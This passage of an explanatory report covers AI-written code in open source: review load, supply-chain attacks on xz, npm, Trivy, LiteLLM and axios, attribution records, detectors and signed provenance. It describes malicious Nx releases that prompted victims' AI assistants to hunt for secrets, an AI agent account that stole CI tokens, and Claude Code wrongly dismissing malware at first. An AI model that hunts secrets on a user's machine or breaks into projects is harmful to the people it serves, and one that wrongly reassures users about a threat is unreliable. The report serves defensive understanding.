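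De Icaza objects to rules about how someone wrote the code. He offered the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in production, and disclosed that he had used AI. The project rejected the fix under its AI rules. A contributor who concealed the use of AI might have got the same fix accepted. His team has another 60 to 80 improvements in its own copy of Godot. De Icaza sympathizes with Godot's need to protect its reviewers, and acknowledges that his approach is harder for a large project with few core maintainers.

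Larger projects than the SwiftTerm library have also handled more code. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) examined all 33,228 merged pull requests from vLLM and SGLang, two fast-growing projects for running language models. Merged changes, contributors and comments per change all rose substantially. People, not bots, wrote 80% to 85% of the additional comments. The study has no comparison group, and because it leaves out unmerged pull requests, it can't show how long the queue became. Still, it shows that a project can accept much more code without discussing each change less.

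Developers in the Linux Foundation survey estimated that AI cut the time they spent on review by more than 40% and on writing by about half. These are guesses, and the estimated savings were smaller on complex work. If they are roughly right, Ana could do about eight reviews in her five hours instead of five, enough to keep up with the eight arrivals in the earlier example. Her backlog would start growing again if arrivals rose further.

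### How closely do people read what they accept?

GitHub records comments and approvals but can't record whether someone read the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had been reviewed only by AI tools. A person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

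Human code often gets no visible review either. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test. Without these and other automated commands, there were about 43 human comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. These counts include remarks as brief as "thanks".

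The sample includes both rejected and accepted pull requests, and Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. A maintainer may also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. The study therefore doesn't show what share of accepted AI-written code a person has read.

Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou studied 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 and found that a single developer usually both reviewed and changed them, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). In a project with one maintainer, this is normal for human code too.

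In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but they described much the same checks for both. Reviewers with many changes waiting may also be less careful than they report in a survey.

Lamb has seen maintainers approve changes apparently because a coding agent had approved them, and now tries to review approved pull requests again before anyone merges them. One pull request initially changed more than 1,200 lines of code and tests, and it was hard to tell what it altered. After several rounds of requests, the project merged a 191-line version that showed the new behavior clearly.

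## How have attackers got malicious code into trusted packages?

Attackers usually get malicious code into a trusted package by stealing publishing access. They can then upload a release directly to the registry, without the maintainers ever seeing a pull request. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that most malware on PyPI still arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. The attacks below were more serious because they used packages that people had already installed and trusted. The published accounts don't suggest that AI-written code gave the attackers access.

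### xz: an attacker who became a maintainer

xz is a compression tool that comes with most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid. In 2022, people on the project's mailing list complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to let someone else help. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful patches since late 2021, and gradually gained the right to accept changes and publish releases. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

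In February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils, which contained a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran it. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that activated it was only in the release archive, the file that Linux distributions download and build. Someone who read the whole repository would have found odd test files but nothing that used them.

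Andres Freund, a database developer who was not a security specialist, found the backdoor because logins to a test system had become slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. The login program, OpenSSH, does not use xz's library directly, but Debian and several other distributions add a feature to OpenSSH that needs another library, which in turn needs xz's. The attacker used this transitive dependency to reach OpenSSH.

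In a reply to Freund's message, Patrakov (2024) passed on another researcher's finding that the backdoor let an attacker run commands on the server, which is worse than skipping the password check. Freund published the warning 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. By then, the bad versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux distributions. A backdoor that ran faster might have got into the stable editions.

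Stricter rules for newcomers would not have stopped this attack, because Jia Tan had already done two years of good work and was the kind of established contributor whose code projects such as DataFusion now review first.

### Shai-Hulud: stolen rights that spread by themselves

In September 2025 a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, spread through npm. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access tokens, which are strings that let a program act on a user's behalf. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of other packages its owner could publish. The news site AlgeriaTech notes that the worm also posted stolen secrets publicly on GitHub.

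If the worm had stolen Chen's token in the tiny registry described earlier, it would have published infected versions of timezones and templates. Ana's application depends on both, so her next update could have installed the worm on her computer. If she kept a token there, the worm would then have infected the booking application and reached the clubs that install it.

npm accepted these releases because each came with a valid token. Developers noticed within about a day of the earliest known infected release, and GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages. That number counts packages, not infected machines. It remains unclear how the attackers got the first token.

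npm then tightened its rules. According to VentureBeat, it stopped issuing its older type of token, required a stronger second step at login and limited publishing tokens to seven days. It also offered trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a particular build workflow and the project doesn't have to store a token. VentureBeat argues that the maintainer's account nevertheless remained a single point of failure.

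### Trivy and LiteLLM: a security scanner that stole passwords

Trivy is a scanner that many projects run during their builds to look for known vulnerabilities. On 27 February 2026, an automated account called hackerbot-claw opened a pull request in Trivy's repository. One of the project's automatic checks ran the submitted code with access to the project's secrets, which let the account steal an access token before anyone had read the change (OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026)). Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the intruder kept a working one.

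On 19 March attackers used this remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's reusable build step to point to malicious code, so a project that asked for an old version by one of those labels got the attackers' version. The malicious scanner was available for almost four hours and the malicious build step for about twelve. Both copied passwords and tokens from the builds that ran them.

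One of those builds belonged to LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to many AI providers, and had installed Trivy without specifying a version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies Trivy as the likely source of the breach, and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes the same sequence. On 24 March the attackers used LiteLLM's stolen token to upload two malicious versions of the package to PyPI.

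Neither version had a matching commit in LiteLLM's public source. The standard integrity check still passed because it only confirms that a file is the one uploaded under the publisher's account, and the attackers had uploaded these versions with the real publisher's credentials.

PyPI received the first report of the malicious LiteLLM upload after 1 hour 19 minutes and blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible than LiteLLM's claim that the malicious versions were live for only about 40 minutes, because FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* records an engineer downloading a fresh malicious copy 79 minutes after the first upload.

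People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. One machine can download a package repeatedly, so the number of victims may be lower. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the time the malicious versions were available. Nearly half of the installations therefore took a malicious version, which shows how many accept whatever version is newest.

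Three days later the attackers published malicious versions of Telnyx, another Python package. OpenSourceMalware reports that they probably found its token on a machine that had installed LiteLLM.

### axios: a release without its usual record

JavaScript programs use axios to send web requests. It has 101 million downloads a week, according to *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (Willison, 2026). The lead maintainer of axios, Jason Saayman, wrote an account of the attack, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on a security mailing list.

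About two weeks beforehand, someone posing as the founder of a real company had invited Saayman to a chat workspace. The workspace had the company's branding and what seemed to be profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. During a video meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on the computer was out of date. Saayman installed what looked like an update, which gave the attackers control of the machine and Saayman's npm account.

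The attackers published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. It added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, which contained the malware. Trend Micro reports that automated scanners flagged this dependency within minutes, but Saayman puts the first outside detections at about 01:00. When users reported the problem on GitHub, the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another axios contributor pointed out the deletions at 01:38 and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

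Legitimate 1.x releases of axios come from GitHub's build service with a signed link to their source. Endor Labs found that the malicious 1.x version had neither that link nor a matching commit. npm accepted it anyway because the stolen token was valid.

Nobody knows how many machines the attack affected. At its average rate, axios would have had about 1.7 million downloads in those three hours, but many would have been of older versions. The malware also replaced its own files with clean ones after it ran, so a user who looked at the installed package later would have seen nothing wrong.

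The axios attack came a week after the one on LiteLLM, but Datadog Security Labs (2026) considers the two campaigns unrelated. On the AWS security blog, Amazon's researchers attribute the axios attack to a group linked to North Korea.

### Would better records have stopped them?

| Attack | Way in | Check that failed | Who noticed, and when | Known reach | Effect of an authorship label, build provenance and an SBOM |
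|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz, 2024 | An attacker earned a maintainer's rights over two years | Nobody compared the release archive with the public source | Freund, after 34 days | Mostly pre-release Linux systems | Label: none. Provenance: could have revealed the mismatch. SBOM: clean-up only |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Stolen npm tokens | npm accepted any release with a valid token | Developers, within about a day | More than 500 packages | Label: none. Provenance: could have prevented token-only releases if npm had required it. SBOM: clean-up only |
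| Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026 | A token stolen from Trivy, then one stolen through Trivy | Aqua did not cancel every stolen credential, and LiteLLM did not fix its scanner's version | A FutureSearch engineer, 1 hour 19 minutes after the LiteLLM upload | More than 119,000 LiteLLM downloads | Label: none. Provenance: could have prevented the LiteLLM release if PyPI had required it, but probably not Trivy's. SBOM: clean-up only |
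| axios, 2026 | A fake update on the maintainer's computer | npm accepted a release without its usual provenance | Scanners and users, within about 40 minutes | Unknown | Label: none. Provenance: revealed the fake to anyone who checked, and could have prevented it if npm had required it. SBOM: clean-up only |

An authorship label would have made no difference because an attacker who can publish a release can also falsify or omit the label. It would not have helped with xz either, because a truthful label would have named Jia Tan, whom people trusted, as the author.

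Build provenance could have helped more, but only if someone had rejected releases without it. LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing, so a missing provenance record would not have looked strange. Trivy is a harder case because the attackers used the project's own release system, so a signed record could have accurately linked the malicious file to a malicious commit.

An SBOM would have helped people find the bad versions after someone announced them. For axios, a list made during installation could have been valuable because it would still have named plain-crypto-js after the malware removed its traces. But an SBOM covers a particular piece of software, not everything on a developer's computer. The FutureSearch engineer's own project used a safe version of LiteLLM, and the malicious one arrived through a code editor add-on.

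A simpler precaution, which PyPI recommends, is waiting a few days before installing a new release. A three-day delay would have protected users from the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and axios. It would not have helped with xz, and it can hold up urgent fixes unless users make an exception for them. Waiting also works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime, and the first report about LiteLLM came from someone who had already installed the malicious version.

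### What did AI contribute?

An AI tool did carry the LiteLLM malware onto at least one computer. Callum McMahon, the engineer at FutureSearch, was using the code editor Cursor, which automatically started an add-on that gives AI tools access to an outside service. The add-on fetched the newest version of LiteLLM six minutes after the attackers uploaded it. It accepted any new version, as many ordinary programs do. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* makes clear that nobody had tricked a language model. McMahon set off the malicious package a second time when he opened Cursor again during the clean-up.

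No model chose the package in that case, but coding agents that install software themselves could also install a malicious version. The lookup commands that kept agents up to date in the YUL experiment would have selected the malicious version of LiteLLM that morning.

Attackers also look for AI tools on the machines they infect. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes a July 2026 release that collected the configuration files of AI coding tools, along with cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. LiteLLM was also an attractive target because a single installation may hold keys for several AI companies. In August 2025, malicious releases of Nx, a build tool, prompted AI assistants on the victims' machines to search for secrets.

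The clearest documented use of AI to break into a project is the attack on Trivy in February by an account called hackerbot-claw. OpenSourceMalware describes the account as an AI agent that scanned repositories for unsafe automatic checks. It targeted seven repositories and got into five. Nobody has confirmed whether the group behind the March attacks ran this agent or only used the access it had gained. It is also unclear how much a person directed the agent.

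Other claims about AI in these attacks are guesses. A mistake in the LiteLLM malware made it start thousands of copies of itself, and FutureSearch suggests that a language model probably wrote the malware, but people make such mistakes too. The axios attackers copied a founder's likeness. Saayman compares their methods to a campaign in which Google had described AI-assisted deception, but does not say that AI produced the likeness. OpenSourceMalware points to the speed of the March attacks as a sign of automation, but an ordinary script can change 76 version labels in seconds.

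Amazon claims more broadly that generative AI is "already changing what malicious software packages look like" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). Amazon sees a great deal of malware, so its view deserves some weight, but a change in how malware looks is not evidence that AI made more attacks succeed.

AI also helped detect the LiteLLM attack. After McMahon's laptop froze with about 11,000 processes running, he restarted it and asked Claude Code to investigate. Claude at first insisted that the suspicious commands were not malware and were probably its own. McMahon did not believe this and kept asking. Twenty-seven minutes into the investigation, Claude found the malicious file in the LiteLLM package. It then confirmed that PyPI was still distributing the file, suggested whom to contact and drafted a public warning. McMahon was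 sharing that warning 72 minutes after the attackers uploaded the version he received.

McMahon says he would never have found the file alone. But a less suspicious user might have stopped at Claude's first answer, and the only visible symptom came from a mistake in the malware. One case cannot show how often an AI assistant would catch such an attack or wrongly dismiss it.

### Has the pattern changed?

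Attackers still commonly got in through stolen accounts and tokens at the end of 2026. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports that one compromised GitHub account led to malware in hundreds of packages in August. In November, attackers used maintainers' accounts to publish malicious versions of bee-js and a related desktop program (Socket, *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2*, 2026). Company-owned packages were compromised too. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reports backdoors in 32 packages published under Red Hat's official name.

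However, attackers now also target the systems that build software, not just registry accounts. *Intel 471 Warns of Expanding Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes the same shift. A compromised build system can give a malicious release valid provenance, as happened in August with ten versions of the package OpenAPI React Query Codegen. Checking for a missing provenance record, which exposed the axios release, would not have caught them.

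Attackers now also use credentials stolen from one victim to reach others, as Shai-Hulud and the March 2026 attackers both did. A project's safety therefore depends partly on how quickly people outside the project cancel their stolen tokens. Aqua's incomplete clean-up in early March eventually harmed users of LiteLLM, most of whom had probably never run Trivy.

Attackers also still use older methods. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. The 40,000 figure counts downloads, not infected machines. In December, *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys to Unlock Hidden* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported another eight on PyPI.

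None of these later cases is known to have involved anything like Jia Tan's two years of preparation. Attacks like Jia Tan's may be rare because stealing a token is much easier. But they are the hardest to detect, because the attacker does real maintenance work and publishes through the proper channels. Others may therefore have gone unnoticed.

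## Can a repository record which code an AI wrote?

A repository can record quite precisely which lines an AI wrote if the coding agent reports its edits as it makes them. But contributors have to be willing to keep that record, and later changes to the repository can easily destroy it. Nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the code alone.

### One commit, six records

Suppose Ben wants Ana's application to handle weekly bookings. His coding agent writes 150 lines in a new file. Ben rewrites lines 61 to 90 and adds 20 lines at the end. Of the 170 lines in the commit, 120 are unchanged from the agent's version, Ben rewrote 30, and he added 20.

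| Method | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Git authorship | Ben as the author of all 170 lines |
| Co-Authored-By trailer | Ben as the author and the AI tool as co-author of the whole commit |
| Assisted-by trailer, as the Linux kernel uses it | That a language model helped |
| Generated-by trailer, as Apache recommends it | The name and version of the tool |
| Git AI note | The agent's model and session, and lines 1–60 and 91–150 |
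| Agent Trace record | Lines 1–60 and 91–150 as AI and 61–90 as mixed, with the model and a link to the conversation |

Git AI, which is now part of OpenAI, is an extension for Git, the program most projects use to store their commits. Each time a supported agent edits a file, the agent runs a Git AI command that saves a checkpoint marking the new lines as AI-authored. When a developer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a Git note, a piece of text attached to a commit without changing it. The note lists the line ranges from each session, the tool and model, the person in charge and the address of the full conversation.

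The 30 lines Ben rewrote are harder to classify. Git AI marks lines that a person edits between agent runs as human-authored, although the summary on the project's introductory page, *git-ai*, has a separate "mixed" category. If AI code still counts as AI-written after a person edits it, AI wrote 150 of the 170 lines, or 88%. Counting only the untouched AI lines gives 71%.

### How Agent Trace links a line to a conversation

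Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification that any tool could use to write and read such records. Its main fields are:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Version, ID and timestamp | The version of the format, a unique number for the record, and the time |
| Version control | The system, such as Git, and the commit |
| Tool | The name and version of the program that made the record |
| File | The file's path and the conversations that contributed to it |
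| Conversation | A web address, a contributor and a list of line ranges |
| Contributor | Human, AI, mixed or unknown, and optionally the exact model |
| Range | The first and last line, and optionally a hash, a short code calculated from the text |

Each range of lines belongs to a conversation, which is recorded with its model and web address. A range can also have its own contributor label, so Ben's rewritten lines can be marked "mixed" while the rest of the conversation's lines are marked "AI".

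Line numbers in an Agent Trace record refer to the file as it was in the recorded commit. Suppose Ana later adds ten lines at the top of the file, so that line 100 becomes line 110, and then finds a fault in that line. She runs Git's blame command to find the commit that last changed it, which is Ben's, where the line was number 100. The Agent Trace record for that commit has an entry for lines 91–150, which gives her the model and the conversation.

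This works only if the record is complete. The specification's example of a minimal valid record contains only a statement that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, with no commit, model or conversation address, so a tool could follow the specification and still produce records that are nearly useless to an auditor.

### What happens to the record later

Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, so rewriting a commit creates a new one with a different identifier. A note attached to the old commit can then be left behind. This can happen when a developer rebases commits, which reapplies them on top of newer work, or squashes several commits into one.

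| Event | Trailer | Git AI note | Agent Trace record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squash | Survives if the new commit message keeps it | Git AI merges the notes | Left to each tool |
| Rebase | Survives with the commit message | Git AI copies it to the new commit | Left to each tool |
| Moving code to another file | Stays with the original commit | Can be lost, for example with Git's move command | A hash can identify the code if its text is unchanged |
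| Copying code to another project | Lost | Lost | Lost, unless someone compares hashes across projects |
| Packaging | Usually lost | Usually lost | Lost unless the package includes it |
| Cloning the repository | Included | Git AI fetches it, but plain Git does not by default | Depends on where the tool stores it |

A third club that uses ordinary Git to clone Ana's repository, or make a full copy of it, gets the trailers but not the notes. To get the notes too, the club has to change Git's settings, as *using git notes for ai context* explains, or install Git AI. Git can also copy notes during a rebase, but only if the user has turned this on.

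After a rebase, Git AI automatically goes through the new commits in order and matches their lines to the earlier record, even if someone reordered or adjusted them while resolving a conflict. But Git AI's *Changelog* describes teams that lost or misplaced records during squashes, rebases and merges from other people's copies of a repository. In repositories with about 1,000 commits an hour, so many people were updating the notes at once that some updates never reached the server. Git AI has released fixes for these problems, including a different way to store the notes.

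The hash in Agent Trace can identify code that has been moved, but any change to the text changes the hash. If Ana moves lines 91 to 150 to another file and renames one variable, the hash no longer matches.

Packages normally leave out Git's history, so these records usually don't reach the people who install the software. A project could add the information to the package. *ADR 0005* (2026), a decision record from the attested-delivery project, describes a plan to copy details from AI trailers into signed build provenance. This would preserve the labels, including any that are false.

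### Can software recognize AI-written code afterwards?

Git AI calls detection an "anti-pattern", meaning a bad solution that looks appealing, because an agent can report what it wrote. Those reports don't cover older code or code from contributors who turn reporting off. For such code, an auditor would need a classifier that works on unfamiliar projects, where classifiers do worst.

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov et al., 2026) tested detectors on code from 77 models in nine programming languages. It scored them by macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on human-written and AI-written code. The average detector scored 0.63 when both the language and the kind of program were familiar, 0.42 when only the language was new, and 0.20 when only the kind of program was new. Random guessing would have scored about 0.46 on the whole test.

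Newer methods can do better. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) describes a language model trained to answer with a one-word label. In a 2026 competition that also used unfamiliar languages and kinds of program, it had an F1 score of 0.789, compared with 0.305 for the baseline, an older model called CodeBERT. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports that another team's CodeBERT detector was almost perfect on data like its training set but failed on the competition's test set. A third of the test samples mixed code with ordinary text, and none of the training samples did. A high accuracy figure is therefore of little use to an auditor unless the detector was tested on code similar to the code being audited.

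Detectors also perform poorly on edited code and unfamiliar models. The best classifier that Orel and colleagues tested on edited code mislabeled 58% of code written jointly by people and AI as purely AI-written. Ben's commit would count as joint code. The average detector scored only 0.149 at identifying which model family wrote a sample, and 0.046 for models missing from its training data.

### Watermarks

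A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's provider adds to the code the model writes. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) describes a way to hide the model's name in choices that don't affect how a program runs, such as whether a variable is named num_val or NumVal, or whether a comparison is written a < b or b > a. A detector uses a secret key to read the name back from these choices.

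Watermark detection worked on all 1,750 unedited Python files, with no false alarms. After eight variables were renamed, the watermark survived in 97.6% of files with the settings that best resist renaming, but in only 1.6% of smaller files with weaker settings.

The researchers then asked other language models to tidy the code without changing what it did. After GPT-4.1 rewrote the files, the detector could not find the watermark in any of them. After three other capable models rewrote them, it found the watermark in 0.4% to 1.6% of files. A maintainer could therefore remove a watermark unintentionally by asking an agent to tidy a file.

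Some newer watermarks survive rewriting better. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the watermark in *RoCoMark* (2026) against language models that repeatedly tried to remove it. After the code was rewritten, they recovered 75.3% of the hidden bits, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC for distinguishing marked from unmarked code was 0.742. *SWaRL* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.819 and 0.884 on one set of tasks after rewriting, but the models that rewrote the code were small. Detection at these rates might help an investigator decide where to look, but it isn't reliable enough to establish who wrote a particular file.

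Choi and colleagues say that no watermark in use today can reliably trace code to the model that wrote it. Even if some companies adopted one, people could use an open model that doesn't have it.

### What a false-positive rate does in a large repository

A detector that rarely accuses people wrongly can still produce mostly false accusations if AI wrote little of the code. Call the AI-written share s, the fraction of AI-written files that the detector finds t, and the fraction of human files that it wrongly flags f. Then

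share of flags that are correct = s × t ÷ (s × t + (1 − s) × f).

Suppose a repository has 100,000 files and AI wrote 5% of them. Choi and colleagues tested an existing watermark called STONE, which found 42.8% of marked samples at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 60.4% at 5%. The best classifier on edited code in *AICD Bench* recognized 97.2% of purely AI-written samples as something other than human code, but did the same to 23.3% of the human ones. If these rates held for whole files, and every AI-written file carried the watermark, the results would be:

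| Detector | AI-written files found, out of 5,000 | Human files wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| STONE, 1% false positives | 2,140 | 950 | 31% |
| STONE, 5% false positives | 3,020 | 4,750 | 61% |
| *AICD Bench* classifier | 4,860 | 22,135 | 82% |

An auditor using the classifier would have to check almost 27,000 files to find fewer than 5,000 that AI wrote. If AI had written 40% of the files, 3% of STONE's flags at the stricter setting and 26% of the classifier's would be wrong. Detectors become more useful as AI-written code becomes more common, but by then an auditor may have less reason to single it out.

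### What the Linux kernel and Apache ask for

The Linux kernel project first asked contributors for detailed labels and then simplified them. Its first written rule came with Linux 7.0. In its documentation, the project then asked for an Assisted-by trailer naming the AI tool and model version. Sasha Levin, who had promised to document what developers agreed at a 2025 summit, did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

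On 1 July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing those details with "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026) that the trailers gave AI companies free advertising and that the details had no clear benefit. He would have preferred to drop disclosure completely, because most people other than core contributors ignored the rule, but he accepted that a short label could still prompt reviewers to take extra care.

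Three weeks later, Corbet (2026) sent the change to other developers in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* and noted that at least one maintainer had been removing the trailers before accepting patches. One respondent suggested listing what the model had done instead, such as design, code generation or tests. Another proposal, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, would have deleted the rule. The Linux kernel documentation now uses Brauner's shorter label. Contributors may still name specialized analysis tools in the trailer, but not the model.

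The *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance* from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, suggests naming the tool and its version in a Generated-by or Co-authored-by trailer. Release software might one day collect these trailers into a Tooling-Provenance file to accompany a release.

*Policy recommendations*, an unofficial Apache Software Foundation draft, would reserve Co-authored-by for people, which conflicts with the official guidance. A second unofficial draft from the foundation, *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, suggests describing what the AI did and what the person did. But its example for AI code that a person edited heavily mentions GitHub Copilot only in a sentence, with no Generated-by trailer. A program that searched for trailers would miss a commit that followed this example.

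### When tools get the label wrong

Labels can also be false. On 16 April 2026 Microsoft changed a default setting in its code editor, VS Code, to name Copilot as a co-author of every commit that involved any AI help, even automatic completion of a line. It's FOSS reports that Microsoft did not announce the change. Users who noticed the setting could turn it off, as heise online's *WTF* explains. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the editor added the label even for people who had disabled its AI features. Microsoft reversed the change after complaints.

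False labels like these also inflate counts based on markers.

Automatic records can miss AI-written code too. Git AI depends on the names that agents give to their editing commands. When Copilot's command-line tool, Codex and Cursor changed or added some of these names, Git AI failed to record the affected edits and gave no warning. Until Git AI was updated, a user could easily have mistaken those lines for human work.

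### Can a label direct review?

An AI label could help Ana choose which changes to check closely, but the evidence that AI-written changes contain more defects is mixed. The size of a change or what it affects may be a better guide. If most incoming changes carry the label, it no longer narrows her choice.

The conversation behind a change could help Ana more. If Ben had asked for bookings "every seven days" and never mentioned clock changes, she would know what to test. Git AI lets a developer question an agent that has access to the original conversation. In its example, an agent that read only the code could describe how the program sent usage data, but not why the developers had avoided the standard package. The conversation showed that they didn't want the program to wait for the data to be sent before closing.

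In *Tracybot*, Khval, Albu and colleagues (2026) built a similar tool that shows the prompts behind AI-written lines. Most of the people who tried or assessed it thought it would help with code review. However, the final survey had only 24 participants, mostly students, who looked at screenshots. It measured opinions, and a test of whether reviewers find more faults in code when they can see the prompts would be more convincing.

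### Can it trace faults to one model?

If one version of a model turned out to mishandle clock changes, Git AI or complete Agent Trace records would let Ana list every surviving line that version wrote and check the ones that deal with dates. The kernel's current trailer would not allow this, so Brauner's change removes the information Steve Rostedt wanted for finding patterns of bugs.

Spinellis proposes separate trailers for the tool, the model and the task, which would allow such a search, but gives no example of anyone finding a fault this way. The search would miss affected commits that had no record, so Ana couldn't treat unlabelled ones as safe. Searching all the date code for the mistake itself would also catch the same error in code written by people or other models. The model's name is most useful when the fault is hard to search for directly, as with a tendency to leave out a security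 check.

### Can it settle licence questions?

A label can help someone find code whose licence needs checking, but it can't show that the code is free of copied material. Apache's guidance requires that the tool's terms let the contributor license the output to the foundation. The output must also contain no one else's material, contain such material only with permission, or be something that copyright would not protect even if a person had written it. Apache advises against relying on that last condition alone, because the law on AI output is unsettled.

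A "Generated-by" label with a tool's name does not fully answer any of these questions. A model may reproduce code from its training data without identifying it as copied, and scanners recognize only open-source code that is already in their databases. Agent Trace is not designed to record legal ownership or which training data influenced the output.

A contributor may also need to know which terms applied. On another page, the Apache Software Foundation suggests recording the tool, the subscription level, how the contributor accessed it, and which terms they read and when. *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code* (2026), by a developer who had worked on a company's AI rules, gives the unknown legal risk as a reason to label individual commits, and mentions that Microsoft offers customers of one Copilot plan protection against some legal claims. The name "Copilot" alone would not show whether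 Ben had that plan.

Line-level records could help establish which parts a person wrote. This matters for copyright in the United States, where material that AI produced alone is not protected but a person's own contributions may be. Ben's 20 lines and the 30 he rewrote would be relevant, but a line count would not be enough to determine what is protected, because his creative choices in selecting or arranging the agent's code might also be relevant.

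### Reasons to leave the label off

Voluntary disclosure puts honest contributors at a disadvantage if reviewers treat labelled code more harshly. In the VS Code dispute, some developers feared they could lose their jobs over a false Copilot label. Khval and colleagues recorded AI use automatically, partly because research they cite shows that people under-report it out of concern for how others might see them.

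Participants in the Tracybot study raised the concern that managers might use automatic records to monitor staff. Git AI already offers team leads a dashboard of their team's AI use, but it shows the full text of a conversation only to the person who had it.

Prompts can contain customers' details, passwords or descriptions of unfixed security flaws. Spinellis's format has room for every prompt in the commit message. In a public repository, anyone could read and copy the prompts, and deleting them later would not remove the copies. Git AI instead stores conversations outside the repository, by default on the developer's own computer. This is safer for the developer, but colleagues can't open a conversation that exists only on that computer.

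Most labels are also unsigned claims. The attested-delivery project plans to sign its AI labels only when an agent makes the commit inside GitHub's build service. For code that someone pasted from a chatbot, its format can record a confidence of 0.50 if that person reported the AI use and 0.25 if only software detected it.

Even a complete and accurate record of Ben's 170 lines would not show whether he understands them or whether they work. Agent Trace explicitly excludes judgements of quality, and SLSA keeps the record of who reviewed a change separate.

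## What does signed build provenance prove?

Signed build provenance proves that a build service produced a file in a particular run for a named source repository. It does not prove that the file is harmless. In 2026, attackers published more than a hundred malicious releases with valid provenance, usually by getting a project's own release system to build or publish their code.

### How a release gets its signature

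Ana could publish her booking application with an npm token, but she would have to store the token somewhere, and the September 2025 worm spread by finding such tokens. Trusted publishing removes the need to store one. Ana configures npm once to let a particular workflow, a file of instructions for GitHub's build service, publish her package. Datadog describes this setting as essentially a policy on who may publish what, and from where.

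A release then goes through these steps:

1. Ana marks a commit as version 2.4, which starts her release workflow. GitHub gives the running job a signed identity token that names the repository and the workflow.
2. The job builds the package, calculates the file's hash and writes a statement about it. The format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording how software is made. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its name and hash, then lists claims about it. SLSA defines which claims a provenance statement should contain.
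3. The job shows its identity to Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, and the job signs the statement with a key it uses once. Ana has no long-term signing key to lose.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log. If somebody signs a release from her repository while she is asleep, she can find the entry later.
5. npm compares the job's identity with Ana's setting. If they match, npm gives the job a publishing credential that expires within minutes, as Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*.
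6. When the third club installs the application, its software can recalculate the hash, check the signature and compare the statement with the club's own policy.

The last step matters because anyone can get a valid signature for a build of their own repository. If the club accepts every package with some valid attestation, it will also accept a stranger's imitation of Ana's application. The club has to decide what the statement should contain:

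| Recorded in the statement | Ana's release | What the club could require |
|---|---|---|
| File | The hash of version 2.4 | The same hash as the downloaded file |
| Repository | Ana's | Ana's repository only |
| Workflow and branch | The release workflow, on the main branch | This workflow, on this branch |
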